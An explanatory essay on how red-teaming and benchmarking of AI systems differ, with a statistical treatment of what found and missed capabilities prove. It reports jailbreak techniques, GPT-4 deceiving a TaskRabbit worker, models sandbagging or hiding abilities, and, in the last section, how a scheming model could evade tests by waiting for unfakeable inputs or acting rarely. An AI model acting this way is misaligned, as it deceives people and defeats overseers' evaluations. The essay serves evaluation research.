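# Red-teaming as a search for capabilities in AI systems, and how it differs from benchmarking

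## What red-teaming and benchmarking each set out to show

Red-teaming and benchmarking are two ways of evaluating an AI system, which today usually means a large language model or a product built on one. In red-teaming, testers search one system for something it can do, most often something harmful, and adapt their approach to its responses. In benchmarking, testers run a fixed set of inputs through a system and report how often it behaves in a given way. Developers use both to judge whether a system is safe to release, but the two methods support different conclusions.

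Two testers might study whether a chatbot manipulates the people who talk to it. The first wants to know whether it can do this at all. She may give it a persona, supply it with facts about the user, restart the conversation forty times and keep whatever works, because one convincing success answers her question. The second wants to know how often the chatbot manipulates ordinary users, so he needs conversations that resemble theirs, and he cannot pick them by their results. The testers' answers can seem to conflict and both be right. If the chatbot turns manipulative whenever a conversation opens with one odd role-play, and never otherwise, and one conversation in 100,000 opens that way, then it can manipulate users, but it does so in 0.001 per cent of conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no case about 99 times in 100.

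### Apollo Research's definitions

The manipulation example is adapted from *A Starter Guide For Evals*, an introduction to AI evaluations ("evals") by Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI systems for deception. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, publicly asked for information to help it carry out its tasks under Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI. Apollo replied that few authoritative definitions existed and offered fuller ones of its own.

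Apollo defines an evaluation as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". A capability is something a system can do, such as solve a specific coding problem, and a propensity is how likely the capability is to appear across different scenarios or settings. Red-teaming is a type of evaluation in which evaluators actively search for specific capabilities while interacting with the system. It is meant to show that a capability exists, not how likely it is to occur in typical deployment. Benchmarking is used to measure how likely a system is to behave in a specific way on a certain range of inputs, typically as a guide to its behaviour in real use.

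Because their aims differ, red-teaming and benchmarking call for opposite ways of working with a model. According to the Apollo Research guide, red-teamers should try many inputs and strategies and keep revising them based on what the model does. People who design a benchmark should interact with the model as little as possible, because questions adjusted to one model's behavior will overfit to that model and give misleading results for others.

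The guide describes red-teamers as looking for "capabilities or propensities", while the submission mentions only capabilities. The narrower wording is better. A tester who has tried two hundred prompts and kept the one that worked knows that the behaviour can occur, but she can't tell from that prompt how often it would, because she selected it for producing the behaviour.

Apollo Research adds to its definition of red-teaming that the more rigorous the search for high-risk capabilities, the greater the potential for justifiable confidence in the system. That confidence has to come from a search that finds nothing, since finding a dangerous capability gives nobody confidence in the system, but the definition covers only what a successful search demonstrates. Later in the same submission, Apollo concedes that when an experiment turns up no sign of a property, it is hard to know whether the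 model lacks the property or the experiment was flawed. It thinks that greater confidence in absence would require stronger methods, such as ones that examine a model's internal workings. A more rigorous search therefore justifies more confidence only to the extent that it would have found a dangerous capability if one were there, which researchers can test.

### Existence, absence and frequency

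Red-teaming and benchmarking bear on three kinds of claim, which can be defined using p(x), the probability that a system shows a given behaviour on input x. An existence claim is that p(x) is well above zero for at least one input that testers have tried. A frequency claim gives the average of p(x) over a stated mix of inputs, called the input distribution. An absence claim is that p(x) is negligible for every input that matters, including those nobody has tried.

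Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the usual benchmark score as an average of this kind. Each possible test item has an expected response and is weighted by how often it comes up, and testers estimate the weighted average with the plain mean over the items they have. The score changes when the mix of items changes, even if the system stays the same. In Burden's example, one system scores 80 per cent and another scores 50. The first is probably better, but if the items were trivially easy, neither may be any good. A red team instead looks for the largest p(x), but it can find only the largest among the inputs it thinks to try.

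In the table below, a threat model is a stated account of who might cause what harm with a system, and with what resources.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the system can do X under at least one tested condition | The chatbot can talk a test user into giving up a password | A success that other testers can reproduce, from a prompt that does not supply the answer |
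| Absence: the system cannot do X under any condition that matters | Nobody with an ordinary account and a week to spare can get the chatbot to do this | A search, across the conditions in the threat model, that would very probably have succeeded if the ability were there |
| Frequency: the system does X at a stated rate on a stated range of inputs | The chatbot does this in 3 of every 10,000 customer-service conversations | Enough inputs from the stated range, chosen without regard to results, and a reliable way of judging each response |

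Existence is the easiest of these to establish, and testers readily mistake it for one of the others. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that people often treat red-teaming as an assurance of safety, though it can prove only that a weakness exists, not that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, likewise cautions that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. How much a search that finds nothing should count for depends on how rare the harm is, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a formula for the point at which a benchmark of feasible size stops being adequate.

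People just as often treat proof that a behavior exists as evidence of how frequent it is. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), members of Microsoft's AI red team, write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that when an operation finds a prompt that draws out a harmful response, the team may still not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again, because the model's output is partly random. The team also knows little about why the prompt worked or which others would. It is safer to infer existence from a benchmark result. If a system reliably does X on even one benchmark item, that result is as good a proof that the system can do X as any red team could find, even though nobody was searching for it.

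### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

The claim that a system "can do X" needs a more exact definition, since almost any system can do almost anything with enough help from the tester. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give an informal account and say they know of no rigorous one. A system exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. This often depends heavily on the wording of the prompt and the format of the answer. A system possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the system to exhibit it, meaning a prompt that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

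Their example is translating single words from French into English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because a model that knows no French could look up the word and copy the translation. Its success would show only that it can look things up. Someone who already has the dictionary also gains little French from the model, just as someone who already has complete instructions for a weapon gains little from a model that repeats them.

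Real exercises fall between these two prompts. In one case study, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a language model could run a scam. Their prompt got the model to accept the task by assuring it that no user would be harmed, and also described several persuasion tactics. The team then connected the model to software that converted its text to speech and the user's speech to text. If the prompt had contained a finished script, the team would have learned only that the model could read it out. On Greenblatt's test, the prompt they used probably did not supply the capability, because advice on persuasion is easy to find and the model still had to apply it in a live conversation with a person whose replies it could not predict.

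On this account, a tester needs to find only one good prompt to show that a model has a capability. With that prompt, though, the model must do well on a representative set of inputs, because one correct answer could be a guess. If the tester is looking for a failure, such as the release of a customer's private data, a single occurrence is enough.

A capability is hidden from someone when a prompt would bring it out but that person doesn't know which one. A developer may therefore know about a capability that is hidden from an auditor, and a patient user may find one that is hidden from both. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an unintended case, in which earlier researchers found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. To study the problem in a controlled setting, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities on purpose. Their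 definition covers abilities that a misuser could exploit through an ordinary interface, or that a misaligned model could exploit itself, but they note that it leaves out abilities that a little further training would bring out. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can do that training.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition that would count far fewer abilities. A capability is present in a model if average performance stays significantly above a baseline over a distribution of questions and over a distribution of prompts, and survives small changes in the wording of either. An ability that appears under only one odd prompt out of thousands is not present by this standard. It is "latent", the paper's term for what prompting or steering can elicit, while "absent" describes what only explicit training could add. Greenblatt and colleagues use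 the best reasonable prompt instead of averaging over prompts. The average is more useful to a company choosing a model to answer its customers, because customers will not search for the best wording. It is the wrong measure when searching for dangerous abilities, because the people likely to misuse them will search for the wording that works.

### Where the word comes from, and what people mean by it

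*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red-teaming" to American war simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary, with the Soviet Union in mind, and a blue team defended. The term spread to airport security and computer security, where red-teamers with hacking skills try to break into a particular network or building. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, but when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

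This ancestry helps explain why red-teaming yields existence claims. In a survey of 23 red-teaming tools, CSET compares the practice to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If they get in, the vault has a weakness, but if they fail, the bank has only some evidence that its defences work against the kind of intruder it equipped them to imitate. A team with rope and lockpicks can test the doors, but not whether a fraudster could talk a clerk into opening the vault. That test would require personnel files, and lockpicks would hinder it by arousing suspicion.

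In AI, the term has since broadened, and many bodies use it to mean a search for anything that might go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group tasked with searching for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and identifies the team's ability to adapt to the system it is testing as the main advantage over benchmarks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* treats the practice more broadly still, as a critical-thinking exercise about whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem, with testing by technical people as only one part. *Reality Check* (2025) counts as red-teaming simulations of real-world use, checks on existing safety measures, and events where members of the public try a system under controlled conditions.

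Practitioners also disagree about what red-teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), contractors who test other companies' systems described the job as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager likened it to moderating content in advance. One tester worked from an assigned list of keywords, and discussion was confined to that list, so the work involved little open search. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys the research literature and recent industry cases. It concludes that the term may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

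Writers who separate red-teaming from benchmarking draw the line in different places. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that AI red-teaming is not safety benchmarking, mainly because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that people had already thought of when they wrote it, while a red team can find new ones. Verma and colleagues draw a similar contrast, comparing evaluation to running a software company's standing tests and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Apollo instead draws the line between existence and likelihood, so by its definition a team searching hard for an ability that everyone has known about for years would still be red-teaming.

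Red-teaming is hardest to distinguish from capability elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability. According to CSET's account of its December 2024 workshop on AI testing, which included people from universities, government and industry, the distinction is particularly unclear and people often use the two terms interchangeably. Participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red-teamers and researchers dispute that it always does.

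From here on, red-teaming means an evaluation that actively searches a given AI system for a specific capability or failure and adapts to what the system does. Elicitation is part of red-teaming. Benchmarking means an evaluation that runs a fixed set of inputs and reports how often the system behaves in a given way. CSET includes Garak, a tool from the chip company NVIDIA, among its red-teaming tools, but under these definitions it is a benchmark because it runs a ready-made set of attacks and can report the share that succeed. A researcher who keeps rewording a maths question until the model solves it is red-teaming, even though they aren't looking for anything harmful.

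In one respect, evaluations have come to divide less cleanly into the two types, contrary to what Apollo expected. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about weaknesses and now increasingly yields attack success rates, the fraction of attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. They argue that such a rate is meaningful only relative to a threat model that specifies which distribution of attacks the testers had in mind. Because the rate is a frequency among attacks, it doesn't show how often ordinary users will meet the behaviour. If the testers kept improving their attacks during the exercise, it also partly measures how quickly they learned.

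### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

A red team may set out to learn what a model can do or whether its safeguards hold. The safeguards include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and filters that block inputs or outputs. Results about one are poor evidence about the other. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still know a great deal of chemistry, and an attacker who tricks a model into answering may get confident but wrong answers.

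CSET suggests that an exercise meant to test safeguards should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the same model. If the unguarded version does the task and the guarded one does not, the safeguards are making the difference, and it is worth testing how much pressure they withstand. If neither version does it, the safeguards had nothing to stop. Bullwinkel and colleagues give an example of the second situation. Attackers sometimes disguise a request in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. A small model may be unable to read base64, so the attack fails, and testing the model for it would probably be a waste of effort. A larger model can read the encoding and may follow the instructions. Its greater ability creates a weakness in the safeguards that a test of the small model would not have revealed.

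Testers who want to measure a model's abilities have to get past its refusals. The Apollo Research guide advises evaluators to learn how to do this, and to retrain models where necessary, because a malicious actor would likely do the same. Refusal training can also make a model seem to have lost abilities it still has. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which training meant to remove dangerous capabilities often only hid them, and attacks on the safeguards could still bring them out.

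### The objection that this is mere possibility

Burden, who works on AI evaluation at Cambridge, thinks that evals rest on the wrong idea of a capability. People evaluate a system to predict how it will behave on new tasks. He uses "capability" to mean an underlying property that explains performance and so allows prediction. For a system that solves mazes, it might be the largest maze the system can reliably solve. He argues that evals instead treat capabilities as "the mere possibility of behaviour", and overwhelmingly of undesirable behaviour. Knowing that a system could do something under some prompt is little help in predicting what it will do later.

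Burden argues that most people have many of the capabilities that evaluators call dangerous, but that social norms and incentives keep most of them from using those capabilities dangerously. He expects the same of any sufficiently intelligent entity. The skills used to write malware are also used to defend against it. He concludes that testers would do better to identify the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

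A result he does not use could support his objection. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any non-zero probability of producing an output, a sufficiently long prompt exists that will elicit it. If that is right, nearly any output is possible under some prompt, and claiming without limits that a model can produce one conveys hardly any information.

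But possibility matters when someone will try to bring the behaviour about. A frequency holds only for a given mix of inputs, and an attacker chooses the inputs. In the manipulative chatbot example, one conversation in 100,000 opened with the role-play that triggered the behaviour. Someone who wants a manipulative chatbot and knows the role-play can open every conversation with it, which makes the rate 100 per cent for them. Others may soon do the same, because hand-made attacks of this kind circulate widely on online forums, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. If they do, last month's frequency will be a bad forecast of next month's. Burden himself accepts that red-teaming is a powerful way to identify how malicious actors could misuse a system. His comparison with people is also weaker here, because norms that restrain most people do not stop the few who would look for such a chatbot.

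To meet the point about very long prompts, the existence claim must state which prompt worked, with what access, after how many attempts and with how much skill. Security engineers already reason this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the engineers' aim as raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain. Greenblatt's requirement that the prompt be reasonable also helps, because it rules out prompts that succeed by containing the answer.

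Burden's demand for prediction still applies to harms that users set off by accident. When a distressed person asks a chatbot for help and gets a damaging answer, nobody was searching for the input that produced it, and the developer needs to know how often this happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a benign user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it.

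*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears. Stopping there does not show whether a user could act on the content, or how far the same user would have got with an ordinary web search. Answering those questions takes a randomised trial in which some people get access to the AI system, others do not, and researchers compare how well the two groups perform. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out standards for such trials.

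## Theory: what a find proves and what a failed search proves

One success shows that an AI system can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. A failed attempt shows only that one input didn't work, and if the system's output is partly random, the same input might work next time.

If testers could try everything, failing to find a capability would prove that the model lacks it. *Missing data as data* uses burglary reports to show why coverage matters. If reports from 99 per cent of a city's people include no burglaries, there were probably few or none, but the same result from 10 per cent of the people is much weaker evidence. Testers of a language model can try only a minute fraction of the possible prompts. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on capability.

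In practice, testers can be wrong when they think they have found a capability, and a failed search can be strong evidence that a capability is absent without proving it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the capability if the model had it.

### How a reported success can be false

Red teams often use software to judge whether an attack has worked, because a large exercise produces more responses than people can read. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two small open models from Meta, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Eight automatic evaluators scored all 1,040 responses, and the first author also labelled every response by hand. The hand labels gave success rates of 4.2 per cent for Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama-3, while the evaluators' figures ranged from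 1.9 to 7.7 per cent.

The individual judgments were worse than those rates suggest. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses and the human labeller counted 48 successful attacks, but only 13 responses were on both lists. Of the tool's 34 false alarms on Llama-3, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons. The tool checks only the response, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A tester who relied on it would have reported some refusals as successful attacks.

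One person's labels are not definitive, and some of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Testers therefore need to define success before they start searching.

A longer search is more likely to produce a false success, because the evaluator may wrongly pass any failed attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates this risk for an evaluator that wrongly passes a fraction f of failed attempts. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 50 failed attempts, the chance is about 39.5 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is hypothetical, but at least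 three of the eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested had higher error rates when judged against the hand labels.

Suppose a red team searches 1,000 systems for a capability that 300 of them have. The search reports a success on 90 per cent of those 300 and a false success on 39.5 per cent of the other 700. That gives 270 real successes and about 277 false ones, so a reported success is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose a second evaluator, whose mistakes are unrelated to the red team's, rechecks each reported success, passing all the real ones and 1 in 100 of the false ones. About three false successes remain, and a reported success is now right 99 per cent of the time. A claim that a system has a capability is worth little without such a recheck, which usually takes little work compared with the search.

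A find can be false even when the scoring is accurate, if the tester supplied the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues' French-English dictionary is an obvious case, but testers can also help without noticing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. His trainer was unknowingly cueing him by breathing out. In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim. When he reviewed the videos, he saw that the trainers had been prompting Nim to make the right signs.

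Summerfield and colleagues apply the lesson to a famous story about GPT-4. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. It deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell what other hints it got. At most, the episode shows that GPT-4 could tell a plausible lie in that situation, not that it could have come up with the plan or carried it out alone. One way to check whether prompts gave this kind of help is to see if a system known to lack the capability also succeeds with them.

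A find may also be a fluke. Washoe, another chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers took this as a sign of real language, but, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, researchers of the time had no estimate of how often such combinations would turn up by chance. A language model can also succeed by chance, so testers should rerun a successful prompt many times. A prompt that works one time in 20 will fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, and it takes about 60 reruns to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5 per cent.

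To confirm a find, researchers need to reproduce the prompt's result, but not the search that found it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on an automated attack that researchers ran three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random seed. They compared which harmful behaviours each run had produced, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement between runs averaged 0.62, while the grader's agreement with itself on identical responses was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the search. A prompt that works in one run still works if the next run misses it, but a run that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because another seed might have found something. Results from human red teams vary too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the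 model's access to tools can all significantly influence the outcome.

Selecting the best result is harmless if the claim is only that a capability exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades evidence as insufficient when researchers have cherry-picked prompts or results, when the prompting artificially induces the capability, or when there are no checks on whether the finding is robust. Cherry-picking is a serious fault in a claim about how models tend to behave, but a red team's job is to discard the prompts that fail and keep the one that works. The other two objections apply fully to red-team findings.

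### What a failed search does to the probability

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has the capability. Let d be the detection power of the search, which is the probability that it finds the capability if the system has it. Assume for now that the testers verify their successes well enough to have no false finds. There are two ways for the search to come up empty. It may have missed a capability that the system has, which has probability π(1 − d), or the system may lack the capability, which has probability 1 − π. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the capability is present after a failed search is

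π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

With a prior of 30 per cent and a detection power of 0.5, this is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 per cent. The table gives the result for other values.

| Probability before the search | After failure, power 0.1 | After failure, power 0.5 | After failure, power 0.9 | After failure, power 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
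| 70% | 68% | 54% | 19% | 2% |

When a search with low power fails, the probability that the system has the capability barely changes. Raising the power from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the chance of missing a capability that is present from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, so a failed search leaves about a tenth as much doubt. The remaining doubt also depends on how likely the capability was before the search. If the system was quite likely to have it, perhaps because its predecessor nearly did, a failed search with power 0.9 still leaves about a one in five chance that the capability is present.

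In this sense, Apollo Research is right that a more rigorous search can justify more confidence. But rigour has to mean detection power, which extra effort doesn't always increase. If two searches each have power 0.5 and miss for unrelated reasons, their combined power is 0.75, and the 30 per cent probability falls to about 10. But if half the systems with the capability show it only when they have a certain software tool, and the team never supplies that tool, the power can't exceed 0.5 however many months the team spends, and the probability can't fall below 18 per cent.

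Testers cannot tell a search's detection power directly from its failure. To measure it, they need a positive control, a system they know has the capability. They run the same search on the control and see how often it succeeds. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such systems, but almost none report how often their searches succeed on them.

Even a perfect record on a small set of controls doesn't show that a search has high power. If a team runs its search on ten control systems and succeeds on all of them, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the power is at least about 0.74, because a search with that power would succeed on all ten about one time in 20. To show a power of at least 0.95 with the same confidence, the team would need 59 successes without a failure. A team can run an automated search that often, but few could afford 59 campaigns by human experts.

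The control also has to be about as hard to detect as the thing the testers are looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) reports this problem in affective audio modelling with physiological recordings, where a failed measurement and an absent effect give the same number. The positive controls passed and the analysis of individual people returned a clean null, but a later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper notes that such a null "can still be a negative result about nothing at all". Similarly, a model that shows a capability whenever anyone asks is a poor control for a search for one that appears under one prompt in 10,000.

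### Zero harmful outputs on a benchmark

A benchmark that finds no harmful outputs supports a claim about how often they occur. Suppose a system produces a harmful output with probability p on each prompt, independently of the other prompts. The probability of n harmless responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 0.05, because any higher p would produce n harmless responses less than one time in 20. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

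For AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. If its queries resembled AdvBench's, a service that handles ten million queries a day could produce up to about 57,000 harmful outputs a day and still be consistent with no failures on the benchmark. To lower the bound to one harmful output a day, testers would need to run about 30 million prompts without a failure.

The 57,000 is a ceiling, and the true number may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds the rule in the medical literature as early as 1975. On regulators' guidance, drug-safety staff now use it to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. This treats the ceiling as an estimate, so a side effect that nobody saw in the trials may, paradoxically, be listed as more common than it is.

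*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises asking two things when researchers report no serious harm: how thorough their detection methods were, and how many patients they studied and for how long. On a benchmark, thoroughness depends largely on the evaluator. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench benchmark's own classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that the human labeller counted as successes. If it flagged nothing in a run of 520 prompts but missed the same share of harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. With OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed a larger share, the bound would be about 2 per cent.

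The number of prompts can also be misleading. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within clusters. One of Kaur's examples has clusters of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, which makes the divisor 3.4. If AdvBench's prompts were clustered the same way, all 520 would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise to roughly 2 per cent. Clustering makes a clean result less informative, though Kaur cautions that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation.

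None of these corrections helps if users send different prompts from the ones on the benchmark. For example, a model might refuse every harmful request in English and comply with every one in Zulu. An English benchmark would find no failures, however large it was. The resulting bound would be correct for English prompts, but it would not apply to a service whose harmful requests arrive mostly in Zulu. Kaur argues more generally that failures can occur on inputs that the benchmark almost never samples and that users send almost all the time. Without some assumption that links the two mixes of inputs, a benchmark with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with real queries suggests that nobody should make this assumption by default.

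Benchmark reports rarely make these limits clear. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or only on the proportion of passes and failures. Benchmarks typically gave that proportion without a confidence interval, and some presented it as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an observed frequency and combining it with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. By their calculations, systems with similar benchmark scores can then differ by an order of magnitude in implied risk.

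### Kaur's comparison of clean results and failures

The rule of three gives a bound, but it doesn't say how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur, in a single-author preprint from a security company's laboratory, addresses this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. In Kaur's main example, one hypothesis is that the model has an elevated harm rate and the other is that its rate is acceptable, which means half as high. A clean run of n prompts has the likelihood ratio

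[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n,

and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the rate is elevated.

For someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the effect of a clean run of 520 prompts depends on the rates being compared. If they are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If they are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44 per cent, because a clean run is fairly likely at either rate.

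The number of prompts that testers need is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the harm rate. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1 per cent and 46,049 when it is 0.01 per cent. Kaur assumes that testers can run at most 100,000 prompts. At that limit, a clean benchmark can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The reduction needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should want the odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at 1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

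Kaur claims that a clean benchmark result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At an elevated harm rate of 1 per cent and with 520 prompts, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The two are equal at a rate of about 0.13 per cent, and below that the single failure carries more. With a benchmark ten times as large, they would be equal at a rate ten times lower.

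The claim is correct but easy to misread. At an elevated rate of 1 per cent, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, and at the acceptable rate they should produce between two and three. A single harmful output is fewer than expected at either rate, so it is evidence for the acceptable rate, though weaker evidence than a clean benchmark. Kaur notes that a single failure counts in the model's favour at any elevated rate above about 0.27 per cent, which is twice the crossing point. A clean benchmark outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

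A company that wants to know whether its chatbot fails less often than last year's is comparing rates, so it can treat one failure in 520 as good news. But if that one failure is a working exploit, it shows that the chatbot can produce one. Kaur gives a reproduced find a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that a search of an incapable model ends in a false find. If that happens in 1 in 100 searches, the ratio is 100. This assumes that the search would certainly succeed on a capable model. If its detection power is only 0.5, the ratio is 50, which is still strong evidence.

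### Adaptive campaigns and two elicitation rates

Kaur extends the analysis to adaptive red-teaming by replacing the harm rate with two elicitation rates. A search elicits harm with probability q1 from a model with elevated risk and with probability q0 from an acceptable model. A failed search multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

If a campaign succeeds on 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that a model is risky by nine. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at an elevated rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign instead succeeds on 85 per cent of acceptable models, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and if it succeeds equally often on both kinds, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. Kaur concludes that an attack success rate is the wrong measure of a red team's worth because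 it leaves out q0, the success rate on acceptable models. Chouldechova and colleagues raise a different issue, whether two attack success rates measure comparable things. Kaur's campaign figures are illustrations and were not measured on a real red team.

The calculation treats a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last response, has not made 100 independent attempts, because one mistaken idea at the start can spoil them all. Kaur counts a second trial only when someone starts again from scratch with a different operator or random seed. Five failed campaigns of the 90-and-10 kind would then divide the odds by about 59,000. That is hard to believe of any real red team, because five experts who have read the same papers may all overlook the same trick, and a new seed doesn't give a program new kinds of attack.

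Testers can estimate q1 with a positive control, but if the model under test is sandbagging, a cooperative control will make the search look better than it is. Kaur admits that q0 is harder to estimate, because testers have to know how the search performs on a model that is in fact acceptable. In a search for a capability, q0 is the rate of false finds, and testers can reduce it towards zero by checking each find. In a search for bad behaviour, q0 may stay high even with careful checking, since an acceptable model may also misbehave under enough pressure.

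### Redwood Research on looking for schemers

That difficulty is central to *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The essay is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims and tries to subvert the developer's safety measures. A developer might search for inputs that make a new model do something very bad, and release the model if nothing alarming turns up. Redwood Research thinks such a search could plausibly give strong evidence that a model is scheming, but not very strong evidence that it isn't.

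The essay describes a hypothetical developer who wants to block 95 per cent of scheming models and only 10 per cent of the others. To pass, a model would need results that are about 20 times as likely from a non-scheming model as from a scheming one. The essay suggests that red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2, and that even 10 would be very hard to reach. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of scheming before the test, a pass with a factor of 20 lowers that chance to about 1 per cent, while a factor of 2 lowers it to 11 per cent. If there are no false finds, those factors correspond to detection powers of 0.95 and 0.5.

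One reason for the low estimate is that a schemer could wait for inputs that testers could not have faked. For example, it might act only when its context is at least a million tokens long and contains research papers and experimental results from after its release. A schemer could also act on a small, arbitrary share of its inputs. Redwood Research thinks developers can probably test about 0.1 per cent as many inputs as a model will receive in use. Suppose that means 10,000 inputs in testing and ten million in use, and the model misbehaves once in a million. The chance of seeing this in testing is about 1 per cent, but there will be about ten incidents in use. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean inputs exclude only rates above 300 in a million. Acting this rarely fails as a strategy if the model will get few chances to do serious damage, because it would miss most of them.

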